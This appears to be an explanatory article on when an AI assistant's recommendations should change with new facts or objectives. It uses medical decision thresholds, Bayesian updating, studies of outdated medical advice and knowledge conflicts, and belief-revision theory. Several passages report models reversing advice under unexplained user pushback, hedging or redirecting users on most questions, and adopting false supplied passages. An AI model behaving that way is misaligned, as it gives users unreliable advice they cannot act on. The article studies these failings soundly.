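# How stable an AI assistant's recommendations remain when facts or objectives change

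## What does it mean for a recommendation to be stable?

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next. People now ask these assistants questions they intend to act on, such as whether to start a medicine, accept a settlement or move a pension. The reply often contains a recommendation, which is the option an adviser names as best given certain facts and a certain objective. The stability of a recommendation describes when that option changes and when it stays the same. Researchers in medical decision making have studied this in human advisers since the 1970s, and their tools need little change to work on AI assistants. Most experiments on AI assistants are also medical, largely because medicine has dated records of when its facts changed.

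A recommendation depends on beliefs about the facts, ideally with a probability attached to each, and on an objective. The objective is what the advice is for, including how much each kind of error or outcome counts. *How do physicians decide to treat*, an empirical study of doctors' choices, uses the example of a sore throat. The doctor must estimate the probability of a streptococcal infection and separately judge whether an antibiotic's benefits outweigh its harms. Two doctors can agree on the probability and still give different advice if one worries more about side effects.

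### The decision threshold

Take the simplest version of the choice. A patient may or may not have a disease, no further tests are available, and the adviser must say "treat" or "wait". Treating a healthy patient has a cost, c_FP (FP for "false positive"). Leaving a sick patient untreated has another, c_FN (for "false negative"). Correct choices cost nothing. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, then

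- treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, since it is a mistake only when the patient is healthy;
- waiting has an expected cost of p × c_FN, since it is a mistake only when the patient is sick.

Treating is the better option when its expected cost is the smaller of the two. Rearranging that inequality gives the rule

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best option changes. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for clinicians, credits the formula to a 1975 article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer and writes it as C / (C + B), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient. The two versions agree because a missed patient loses exactly the benefit that treatment would have brought. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the value of each of the four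 possible outcomes (sick or healthy, treated or not) and arrives at the same quantity, written as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone healthy.

If a patient considers a missed case four times as harmful as needless treatment, the threshold for treating is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. A patient with a 0.30 probability of disease is above it, so the advice is to treat. Counting each needless treatment as 1 unit of harm, treating 100 such patients means 70 needless treatments and a total harm of 70, while waiting means 30 missed cases and a total harm of 120. "Treat" is therefore a mistake for 70 of the 100 but still the best advice anyone could give them without knowing more. This means that an adviser's record of being proved right is a poor guide to whether the advice was sound.

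The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both leaves it at 0.20. One can also calculate the ratio from the threshold, as *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does for the decision to send a suspicious sample to an expert. There, a threshold of 0.05 implies that a missed cancer is about 19 times worse than an unnecessary referral, and a threshold of 0.30 implies that it is only about 2.3 times worse. Real thresholds vary widely. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians would start blood thinners at a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot in the lung if an allergy ruled out the definitive test. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

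The costs mix facts with values. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the two by multiplying the treatment's measured harm, which trials can inform, by a number for how heavily the patient weighs that harm against the harm of the disease. Only the patient can supply that second number. A new fact can therefore change the advice without changing anyone's estimate of whether the patient is sick. If a new trial halved the treatment's net benefit in the running example, the cost of a missed case would fall from 4 to 2, the threshold would rise to 0.33, and the patient at 0.30 should now wait.

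The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent, but Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this often fails. For a patient who has already had one blood clot, the "disease" is the next clot, which is also the outcome that treatment should prevent, so the formula counts it twice. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of a further clot must be before treatment is worth its harms. They also report that clinicians have made little use of the original model because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. The formula can still serve as a yardstick for simple cases, but its threshold describes how advice should behave under stated assumptions much better than how doctors actually behave.

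### What new evidence should do

When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule fixes how far the probability should move. The rule is easiest to use in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define the likelihood ratio of a test result as the probability of that result in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who do not. Then

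odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. In one worked example, a patient has a 0.1 probability of obstructive airway disease, and the doctor then learns that he has smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for more than 40 years. That history has a likelihood ratio of about 20, which raises the probability to about 0.7.

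The patient whose probability is 0.30 has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If a test comes back with a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the odds fall to 0.30 and the probability to about 0.23, which is still above 0.20, so the advice stays the same. If the ratio is 0.4, the odds fall to about 0.17 and the probability to about 0.15, so the advice changes to "wait". The break-even ratio is about 0.58, which lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.25, equivalent to a probability of 0.20. Weaker evidence, with a ratio between 0.58 and 1, should not change the advice.

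Both kinds of result are common. Deeks and Altman give a ratio of 0.73 for *not* having the 40-year smoking history, which is mild evidence against airway disease and would not move our patient across the threshold. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a ratio of 0.35 for coronary artery disease after a normal exercise test, and a result that strong would move our patient across it. But a normal exercise test usually would not change the decision for a patient whose chest pain is typical of heart disease, because it lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.76, and most physicians would treat at well below 0.76. The primer's rule is therefore to order a test only if some result could move the probability across the threshold.

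What makes this awkward for anyone watching from outside is that the belief moves by degrees while the advice moves all at once. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which lies on a continuum, and a decision to act or not, which does not. An adviser who says "treat" before and after the 0.7 result may have updated perfectly, or may have ignored the result. The difference shows up only later. If a second result arrives with a ratio of 0.7, the adviser who took in the first one goes from 0.23 to about 0.17 and correctly switches to "wait". The adviser who ignored the first goes from 0.30 to 0.23 and keeps saying "treat". (This assumes that the second test carries its full weight after the first, which *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns is seldom checked in practice.)

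Real advisers can also choose to find out more before recommending for or against an action. Pauker and Kassirer added this option to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) by replacing the single threshold with two: withhold treatment below the lower, test between them, and treat without testing above the upper. The recommendation still changes when the probability of disease crosses a threshold.

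### When a change is warranted

The objective can change while the facts stay fixed. Suppose the patient with a 0.30 probability of disease explains that treatment would keep her from work she cares about, and that on reflection she considers needless treatment just as bad as a missed case. The threshold for treating is then 0.50, which is above her probability, so the advice should change to "wait", for a reason no medical test would have shown.

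A *warranted change* is a change of advice that new facts or a new objective require. An *unwarranted change* is a change of advice when neither the relevant facts nor the objective has changed enough to require it. *Inertia* is keeping the old advice when new facts or a new objective require different advice.

| What happens | Probability of disease | Threshold | Best option | Fault if the adviser says otherwise |
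|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result with likelihood ratio 0.7 arrives | 0.23 | 0.20 | Treat | Unwarranted change |
| A result with likelihood ratio 0.4 arrives | 0.15 | 0.20 | Wait | Inertia |
| The patient now weighs both errors equally | 0.30 | 0.50 | Wait | Inertia |
| The patient says "are you sure?" and gives no reason | 0.30 | 0.20 | Treat | Unwarranted change |

Neither constancy nor responsiveness is therefore enough to make an assistant's recommendations good. An assistant that said "treat" to everyone, whatever the test results, would be perfectly constant but would fail the two middle rows. One that reversed itself at every new message would get those rows right and fail the other two. An experiment needs both kinds of row to distinguish a good adviser from both a stubborn one and a pliable one. Repeating a question and counting how often the answers match is also not enough, since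 repeatable answers can be wrong.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, separates two ways to score an adviser. One compares its choices with an answer key. The other checks whether its choices are consistent with one another by a stated standard, responding to the probabilities and the stakes as that standard prescribes. The two scores can differ, because an adviser can be fully consistent but disagree with the key if its values differ from those behind the key, or match the key on one question while contradicting itself across several. Helzner also warns against using outcomes as the key, because a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, as the example of the 70 healthy patients above shows. His standard is the one behind the threshold formula, which is to choose the option with the best expected result given one's own probabilities and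 values. He does not claim that it is the only correct theory of rational choice, and the argument here does not need it to be, but it does need some standard, stated in advance, to give the word "warranted" a meaning.

### Why advice near the threshold flips easily

A recommendation can flip without anyone having made a mistake. If the estimated probability is 0.21 and the threshold is 0.20, a tiny downward revision reverses the advice, and any realistic estimate is uncertain by at least that much.

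Statisticians have measured this effect in clinical prediction models, the formulas that turn a patient's characteristics into an estimated risk. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 40,830 patients. They then rebuilt it 500 times, each time on a random resample of the same records, and checked how often a patient's estimated risk crossed a threshold of 0.1. With the full data, this seldom happened except to patients whose original estimate was very close to 0.1. When they started from only 500 patients, some people with an estimated risk of 0.2 had a 15 to 20 percent chance of falling below the threshold in a rebuilt model. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* reports a similar pattern for a model of acute kidney injury.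 With 20,413 patients in the data, the median probability of landing on the wrong side of a 10 percent threshold was zero, but the highest for any patient was 0.50.

These are conventional statistical models, but the reasoning applies to any adviser whose estimates vary. A language model's estimates do, if only because most assistants choose their words partly at random. An assistant whose estimate varies between 0.18 and 0.24 from one conversation to the next will repeatedly contradict itself about a patient near 0.20, while the same variation around 0.60 would not change its recommendation.

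Flips of this kind also do little damage. In the running example, the expected cost of choosing the wrong option is the distance between the probability and the threshold, multiplied by five (the sum of the two costs). At 0.21 the wrong choice costs 0.05, and at 0.60 it costs 2, forty times as much. Exactly at the threshold the two options are equally good, and Helzner notes that the standard then leaves the choice open. So a count of how often an assistant changes its mind is hard to interpret without knowing how far each case was from its threshold. A reversal at 0.60 with no new information is a real defect, but one at 0.21 mostly indicates that the adviser should have said the case was close.

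### Where a language model gets its facts and its objective

A human doctor's beliefs come from medical school, from reading, and from the patient in the room. A language model has rough counterparts.

During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a vast collection of text well. Much of the factual content of that text ends up in the weights as the model's *stored knowledge*, also called parametric knowledge. This knowledge has no dated entries that an editor could look up and amend. It also ends where the training data end, so it doesn't include a drug warning issued the following month.

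The other source is *supplied text*, also called context, which consists of the documents and messages the model receives along with the question. A user may paste in a laboratory report, or the assistant may run a web search and add the results. Supplied text also includes the conversation so far, because the model normally receives the earlier exchange again with each new message, including its own previous recommendation and any complaint the user made about it. The old recommendation can therefore influence the new one, even though it is not evidence about the patient. Supplied text can also contradict stored knowledge, which is called a knowledge conflict, and sound advice then depends on which of the two is more reliable.

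The objective also comes from several sources. The developer sets defaults through further training that rewards some kinds of answer over others, which can produce, for instance, a general tendency to recommend seeing a doctor. A company that deploys the model in its own product adds standing instructions, which the user usually does not see. A clinic might tell its assistant never to miss an emergency, and a health insurer might tell its own to discourage needless visits. The user may say what matters to her but more often leaves the model to guess. Developers generally train their models to let the developer's rules override the company's, and the company's override the user's, within limits. When nobody states how bad a missed case is compared with needless treatment, the model's advice still implies some ratio between the two.

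That ratio is hard to infer from the advice alone. If an assistant advises the patient in the example to wait, it may have put her probability of disease at 0.15 and weighed the errors 1 to 4, or put it at 0.30 and weighed them equally. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate the probability from the weighting by asking models for the probability of disease in one query and for a decision in another. They gave medical cases to GPT-5 Thinking (at its high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, then calculated which weights on the errors would best explain each model's decisions given its probabilities. The models could also defer, so the calculation included a weight for deferring.

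The same team then changed one input at a time. Some prompts supplied a probability for the case, which should alter only the model's beliefs, while others supplied the costs of each error, which should alter only its objective. The model may not keep the two apart, because both reach it as words in a prompt. If a patient writes "I really don't want to take this drug", a good adviser would raise the threshold for recommending it but leave the estimated probability that she is ill unchanged, since her reluctance is not evidence that she is healthier.

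## Does an assistant's advice follow when an accepted fact is revised?

Sometimes the fact that changes applies to medicine as a whole rather than to one patient. In March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published new guidelines on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. For patients with raised liver enzymes but no severe scarring, they lowered the threshold for recommending treatment from 20,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood, set in 2015, to 2,000. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM-Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of a 36-year-old man with a reading of 3,000. The new guidelines changed the WHO's advice for him from waiting to treatment, although his condition was the same.

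A revision like this can reach an assistant in two main ways. The developer can train a new model on text that includes it, or someone can supply the new guideline along with the question. (Developers can also try to edit a single fact in the weights, which has problems of its own.)

### What stays in stored knowledge

Testing whether a model's stored knowledge is out of date requires questions whose accepted answer changed on a known date. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) took theirs from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. A systematic review assesses all the studies on one question together, and Cochrane often repeats a review when new studies appear. The team collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to turn each review's stated objectives into a question and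 its conclusions into a label of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, contains 16,501 questions with answers.

Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them, which make up a second set, MedChangeQA. One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said they needed better trials to decide, and in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a random 100 items from the larger set and judged 95 percent of the questions and 92 percent of the labels correct. They then checked all 512 changed labels by hand.

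Vladika and colleagues put the questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, without supplying any documents. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek V3, OLMo 2 13B and two models with extra biomedical training, PMC-LLaMA 13B and BioMistral 7B. On the 512 questions whose verdict had changed, the share of answers matching the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0 percent for OLMo 2 to 40.6 percent for DeepSeek V3.

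Some of that outdated advice could be due to chance, because there are only three labels and a program that picked one at random would match the outdated verdict a third of the time. The models' overall scores were also close to chance. The team used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often a model is right when it gives a label with how many of that label's cases it finds. Against the newest verdicts, the eight models scored between 26 and 35, compared with about 33 for random guessing. Six of them scored higher against the outdated verdicts than against the newest, but by less than five points each. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 scored higher against the newest, Llama by 7.4 points.

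A model that tends to give definite verdicts can also appear up to date here, because the most common change was from "not enough information" to one of the two definite verdicts. A model that said "supported" to everything would match 43 percent of the newest verdicts but only 30 percent of the outdated ones.

The stronger evidence comes from the full set of 16,501 reviews. Averaged over five of the models, the score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before it. The end of the training data can explain a drop in 2023 and 2024, but not one that starts in 2017. Vladika and colleagues suggest that older reviews have had longer to spread through news stories, websites and later papers, so they appear more often in training data. They could check this only for OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text. They searched that text for the title of every review and found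 that the typical number of mentions fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews.

This mechanism is plausible, but OLMo 2 does not support it well, since that model had the lowest share of outdated answers of all eight models. A more direct test would check whether a model is wrong most often on the questions where the old review is mentioned far more than the new one.

### How well newer models match current guidance

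Newer models do better, at least on guidance that has been public for a while. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations on the US Preventive Services Task Force's website in May 2025. The Task Force is a panel that grades screening tests, preventive medicines and counselling. It recommends services graded A or B, leaves C to doctor and patient to decide case by case, advises against D, and gives an I when the evidence is insufficient. For each recommendation, GPT-4o wrote a question from the point of view of someone the recommendation applies to, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and wonders about screening for an abdominal aneurysm. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each reply matched the Task Force's recommendation.

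A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 28 models tested in 2025, matching 67 percent of the time. Of the ten tested in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 88 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 81 percent and Llama 4 Scout 50 percent. Three older models were tested in both years and their scores barely changed, so the improvement came from newer models, not an easier test.

Most of the mismatches were hedges. GPT-4.1 mini classed 98 percent of the replies from 2025 and 85 percent of those from 2026 as equivocating or sending the user elsewhere for more information. This explains why agreement in the 2026 results was highest (95 percent) for grade C, the grade that leaves the decision open. It was lowest (41 percent) for grade I.

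Part of the problem is that the models' advice often did not reflect their stored knowledge of the official position. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a letter grade instead of advice, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash matched the Task Force on 94 percent of the items. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.5's match rate on the advice itself from 81 to 96 percent. This gap matters when facts are revised, because an assistant that says "discuss it with your doctor" both before and after a revision has not passed the revision on, even if its stored knowledge is up to date.

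However, the 88 percent does not measure how well advice follows a change, because Johnson and Gaissmaier did not separate recently revised recommendations from ones that had stood for years. If a tenth of the list had changed recently, a model could give the old advice on all of those items and still score 90 percent. The list was also a year old by the second round, which gave developers time to train on it. A harder test would use recommendations revised in the previous few months.

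*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) comes closer by following successive versions of the same guideline. According to Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), who built on its data in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, the study found that models had difficulty with past recommendations and answered inconsistently across time, and that a search tool could provide only limited help. An assistant that doesn't reliably know which guidance came first is less likely to notice that a document it has found is outdated.

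### Giving the model the new guideline

Giving the model the revised text should avoid the problem of stale training data. Siepmann and colleagues tried this on 3 and 4 April 2024, within a week of the WHO's revision, so GPT-4 almost certainly had not been trained on it. They wrote five patient cases on points where the 2015 and 2024 guidelines differ, including the man with a reading of 3,000. GPT-4 answered each case first without the new guideline and then with it attached as a file. Seven doctors judged whether the answers agreed with the 2024 guideline. Agreement averaged 51 percent without the file and 91 percent with it.

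The 51 percent is harder to interpret than the 91 percent. A model that relied purely on the 2015 guidelines should have scored close to zero, since the team chose every case so that the two versions would recommend different treatments. For one patient, with osteoporosis and impaired kidneys, both versions nevertheless allow the drug entecavir. The doctors also disagreed fairly often (their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which would fit with vague answers that only some of them accepted. GPT-4 gave its second answer in the same chat as the first, so its earlier advice was still in the conversation, and it still mostly moved to the new guideline. That is encouraging, but the test used only five cases and a model that is now old, and every prompt named the WHO guideline, which indicated which document the advice should follow.

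Models improve less when the text they are given is less targeted. Vladika and colleagues gave five of their models the abstract of the top PubMed search result for each of the 512 changed questions. Scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best was still only 42 out of 100. The top search result may not be the latest review, or may not be a review.

Zeng and colleagues ran a much larger and more recent test, ChronoEvo. They used GPT-5 to compare older and newer versions of the same guidelines and extract 1,709 changes to specific recommendations. Fourteen models then received the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and had to give current advice. GPT-5 scored each answer on whether it reflected that the guidance had changed, was clinically correct, and included every clinically relevant part of the revision.

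| Model | Recognised the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully incorporated the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the fourteen models. Its answers almost always reflected that something had changed, but more than a fifth of them left out or distorted part of the revision. The middle column probably matters most to someone who has to act on the advice. By that measure, with the new evidence in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong advice about one time in twelve and Qwen3 4B about one time in five.

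Few of these failures came from repeating outdated advice. Zeng and colleagues studied the errors of Qwen3 4B most closely and found outdated content in only 5.9 percent of its answers, although 41.5 percent did not fully incorporate the change. Much more often, the model dropped a qualifier, applied the change to the wrong group of patients or misstated the *strength of the recommendation*, meaning how confident the guideline panel is that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly everyone. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate in full, as one would expect if the main problem is omission.

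Outdated advice appeared most often when a revision changed part of an existing recommendation. It appeared in 10.7 percent of answers about a change in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0 percent where the guideline had added something new. When a panel downgrades "do this" to "consider this", most of the old sentence remains true and the change is easy to miss, but it may matter to a patient who is reluctant to have the treatment.

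Telling Qwen3 4B that the new evidence takes priority cut outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent and raised clinical correctness from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. Full incorporation went from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, a difference well within chance. The instruction reduced the minority of errors that came from repeating old advice but had no measurable effect on the rest.

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its blind spots could affect the whole benchmark. Zeng and colleagues checked for this in two ways. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the gap between recognition and full incorporation at 31.4 points for Qwen3 4B, compared with 32.3 from GPT-5. Two clinicians also graded 300 answers and found full incorporation in 52 percent, compared with GPT-5's 57 percent. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically wrong. The test is easier than ordinary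 use in one respect, because the models were given the right passage and did not have to find it.

### When a model follows a document and when it keeps to memory

A revised guideline creates a knowledge conflict when the model's stored knowledge still contains the old version. Experiments on these conflicts have given contradictory results, two of which Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and the models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and the models adopted it about 96 percent of the time.

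Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the text. A passage with one name swapped still describes the original person, so it contains clues that the new name is wrong, while a passage written around the wrong answer does not. Jeripity Venkata bases this explanation on earlier work and does not test it, but a separate experiment offers some support. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. When they replaced the bare sentence with a fluent passage of around 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) elaborating on the same claim, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

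Whether a model accepts a new claim also depends on what it has already said. Jeripity Venkata took 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and paired each with a false one-sentence answer. In the first version, the false sentence came directly before the question. In the second, the model first answered from memory, then the user said a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. The third, run on 100 of the questions, showed the false sentence but told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer, with "obscure" and "well-known" measured by Wikipedia page views.

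| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When given only the false sentence, four of the five models adopted it almost every time. All but Gemini adopted it less often once they had given their own answer, especially for facts that appear often in training text. For Claude and GPT-5.5, most of this effect depended on the answer being in a real earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 adopted the false sentence 84 percent of the time when its answer was in its own earlier turn, but 98 percent of the time when the user merely wrote "You said"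 followed by that answer. For Llama and DeepSeek, the user's "You said" was enough to lower the rate, to 70 and 80 percent respectively.

An assistant should therefore be most likely to stick to its old advice when it has already made a recommendation and the user then pastes in a newer guideline. The problem should be worst for long-established medical rules that the training text repeats thousands of times. But every document in this experiment was false, so the models that rejected them were right to do so. A good adviser would reject an unsupported sentence about a film director and accept a new WHO guideline, and Jeripity Venkata tested only the first of these. The paper is also a preprint by a single researcher, and its documents are one sentence long. The hepatitis B test had the same structure but used a true and authoritative document, which GPT-4 mostly followed.

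The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five adopted the document's false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted it in about 6 to 12 percent of cases, while Llama and DeepSeek adopted it in 51 and 71 percent. A hospital that tells its assistant to answer only from the attached guideline can therefore expect it to follow revisions closely, but also to repeat any mistake in the file.

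Smaller differences in wording can matter almost as much. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the phrasing of a question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 to 95 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). The largest shift came from replacing a plain question with a sentence for the model to complete, starting with "Of course". Larger models tended to rely on memory more, but the final stages of training pushed different model families in opposite directions. The models were fairly small, at up to 32 billion parameters, and the task mostly involved capital cities. Even so, a claim that a model "trusts documents" or "trusts its memory" seems unsafe if it is based on only one way of asking.

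*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that passages contradicting a model's stored answer shift its output less when the fact is one that changes over time than when it is fixed. The finding comes from DynamicQA, a set of questions Augenstein's group built in 2024 about fixed facts, changing facts and facts that depend on one's viewpoint. How often a fact changes predicted the models' resistance more consistently than how well known it is. An adviser needs nearly the opposite behaviour, since a passage that contradicts a fixed fact is probably wrong, while one that contradicts a changing fact may simply be newer.

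It is unclear how much of this carries over to medical guidance. Jeripity Venkata reports a modest relationship, with a correlation of about 0.27 in magnitude, and found no such pattern among the 450 questions when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of instability. However, nearly all of those questions were about stable facts, so they were a poor test of the pattern. The low rate of outdated content in ChronoEvo suggests that outright resistance is uncommon when a model is given the new guideline evidence, even for a small model like Qwen3 4B.

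Artificial tests may also exaggerate the problem. Augenstein describes a later study by the same group that used real documents collected for fact-checking. Sharp contradictions between the documents and the models' memory were rare, and models disregarded the text less often than in the artificial tests. They made more use of text that was assertive and worded like the question, and were less faithful to long documents. Guidelines tend to be long and full of qualifications, so an assistant may well follow a short, plain statement of what has changed better than the complete file.

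### When authorities disagree about the revision

So far the assistant has had one current answer to follow, but often there are several. Johnson and Gaissmaier cite earlier research that found low agreement between countries' preventive care recommendations. Suppose a national liver society kept the old level of 20,000 units after the WHO had moved to 2,000. The man with a reading of 3,000 would then have two official answers, and his assistant could not choose between them by finding the latest document.

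The assistant's response should depend on why the two bodies differ. If they disagree about a fact, such as how much early treatment reduces the risk of liver damage at low viral levels, the assistant should weigh the evidence and tell the man that the point is contested. They may instead accept the same trials but weigh the outcomes differently. Siepmann and colleagues note that the WHO revision aimed to simplify treatment rules and made more people eligible for treatment, especially where healthcare resources are limited. A body advising well-equipped hospitals could value simplicity less without disputing the trial results. In that case, the man's own view of the burden of long-term treatment would be a better guide than the publication dates.

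Models may handle such revisions badly. Two of the earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that when supplied passages contradict one another, models favour the one that agrees with their stored knowledge. After a recent revision, that will usually be the passage stating the older position. An assistant shown both guidelines would then lean towards the one from the body that had not revised its position, for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Those studies date from 2022 and 2024 and did not concern medical guidance, so this is a prediction about current assistants, not a finding.

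The scoring methods above would not detect the problem, because each treats one body's current guidance as the correct answer. An assistant that sided with the other body for good reasons would lose marks, and so might one that accurately reported the split. When bodies disagree, a noncommittal answer can be correct, but an assistant that hedges on nearly everything will get it right by accident. A fairer test would mix disputed revisions with settled ones and give credit for reporting a disagreement only where there is one.

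## How can a stored fact be corrected so that the advice resting on it changes too?

Correcting a fact does little good if the conclusions people drew from the old version remain. A clinic could change the treatment threshold in its copy of the hepatitis B guideline from 20,000 to 2,000 and still tell the man with a reading of 3,000 to wait, because a doctor wrote that advice into his file last year. Researchers call the missing step propagation, which means carrying a correction through to everything that depends on the fact. By the 1970s, computer scientists had a solution for programs that store facts as explicit statements, but it can't be used for language models because they store facts differently.

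### Recording what each conclusion depends on

The solution was to store the reasons along with the conclusions, as Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems (1979) did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised 2026) counts these systems among the origins of the modern theory of belief revision. Each derived statement has one or more justifications, which list the statements used to derive it, and the program accepts the derived statement only while at least one of its justifications holds.

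The hepatitis case needs four statements:

- *Threshold*: the WHO recommends treatment above 20,000 units. (Premise)
- *Reading*: the man's result is 3,000 units. (Premise)
- *Comparison*: his result is below the WHO's threshold. (Justified by *threshold* and *reading*)
- *Advice*: he should wait. (Justified by *comparison*)

When the WHO lowers its threshold, someone withdraws *threshold*. The program looks for statements whose justification includes it and finds *comparison*, which has no other justification, so the program withdraws that too. *Advice* then loses its only support and is also withdrawn. *Reading* stays, because a blood result does not depend on a guideline. The file now correctly contains no advice, since nothing in it supports any. Once someone enters the new threshold of 2,000, the program combines it with *reading* and derives that the man should start treatment.

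If the file had also listed an independent reason to wait, such as the man's own wish to postpone treatment, the program would have kept *advice*. There would then have been reasons both for and against treatment, a conflict that argumentation frameworks are better suited to resolve.

Truth maintenance works only if someone has written down every premise and every link. It also cannot determine which premise to withdraw when a new fact contradicts several of them taken together.

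### Which beliefs to give up

That choice is the subject of the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Revising K by a new fact p produces a new set, K * p. This set should contain p, be consistent (unless p contradicts itself), and keep as many of the old beliefs as possible. The standard construction has two steps:

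K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The ÷ step removes enough from K that "not p" no longer follows from it. The + step adds p and all its consequences. An adviser who never accepts p shows inertia, and one who gives up more than p requires is likely to make unwarranted changes.

The removal step usually requires a choice between beliefs. Suppose a doctor believes that people with readings below 20,000 do not develop liver damage, and that her patient's readings have always been below 20,000. A scan then shows that he has liver damage. She must give up one of the two beliefs, and logic does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first. General laws normally rank above single observations, so the doctor would suspect a laboratory error before she doubted the rule. That is sensible after one odd scan, but an adviser who doubted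 the results of a large trial in the same way would hardly ever revise a rule.

The requirement to keep as many old beliefs as possible is weaker in the formal theory than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM postulates permit an operation that discards everything except the new fact and its consequences when that fact contradicts an old belief. For example, a doctor who learned that one dose had been revised could forget the rest of medicine and still satisfy the postulates. Later theorists added conditions to protect unrelated beliefs. Others dispute the requirement to accept every new fact, and some versions of the theory include a credibility check before a claim is accepted. An assistant that reads web pages from unknown sources needs that check.

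Two advisers can also hold the same beliefs and react differently to the same correction. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first because he believes Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob does not. Their answers about what the party and Ms Smith would do could not have revealed this difference beforehand. Similarly, two assistants might both state the old hepatitis threshold and advise the man to wait, and only a real or hypothetical correction would show whether their advice depended on the threshold.

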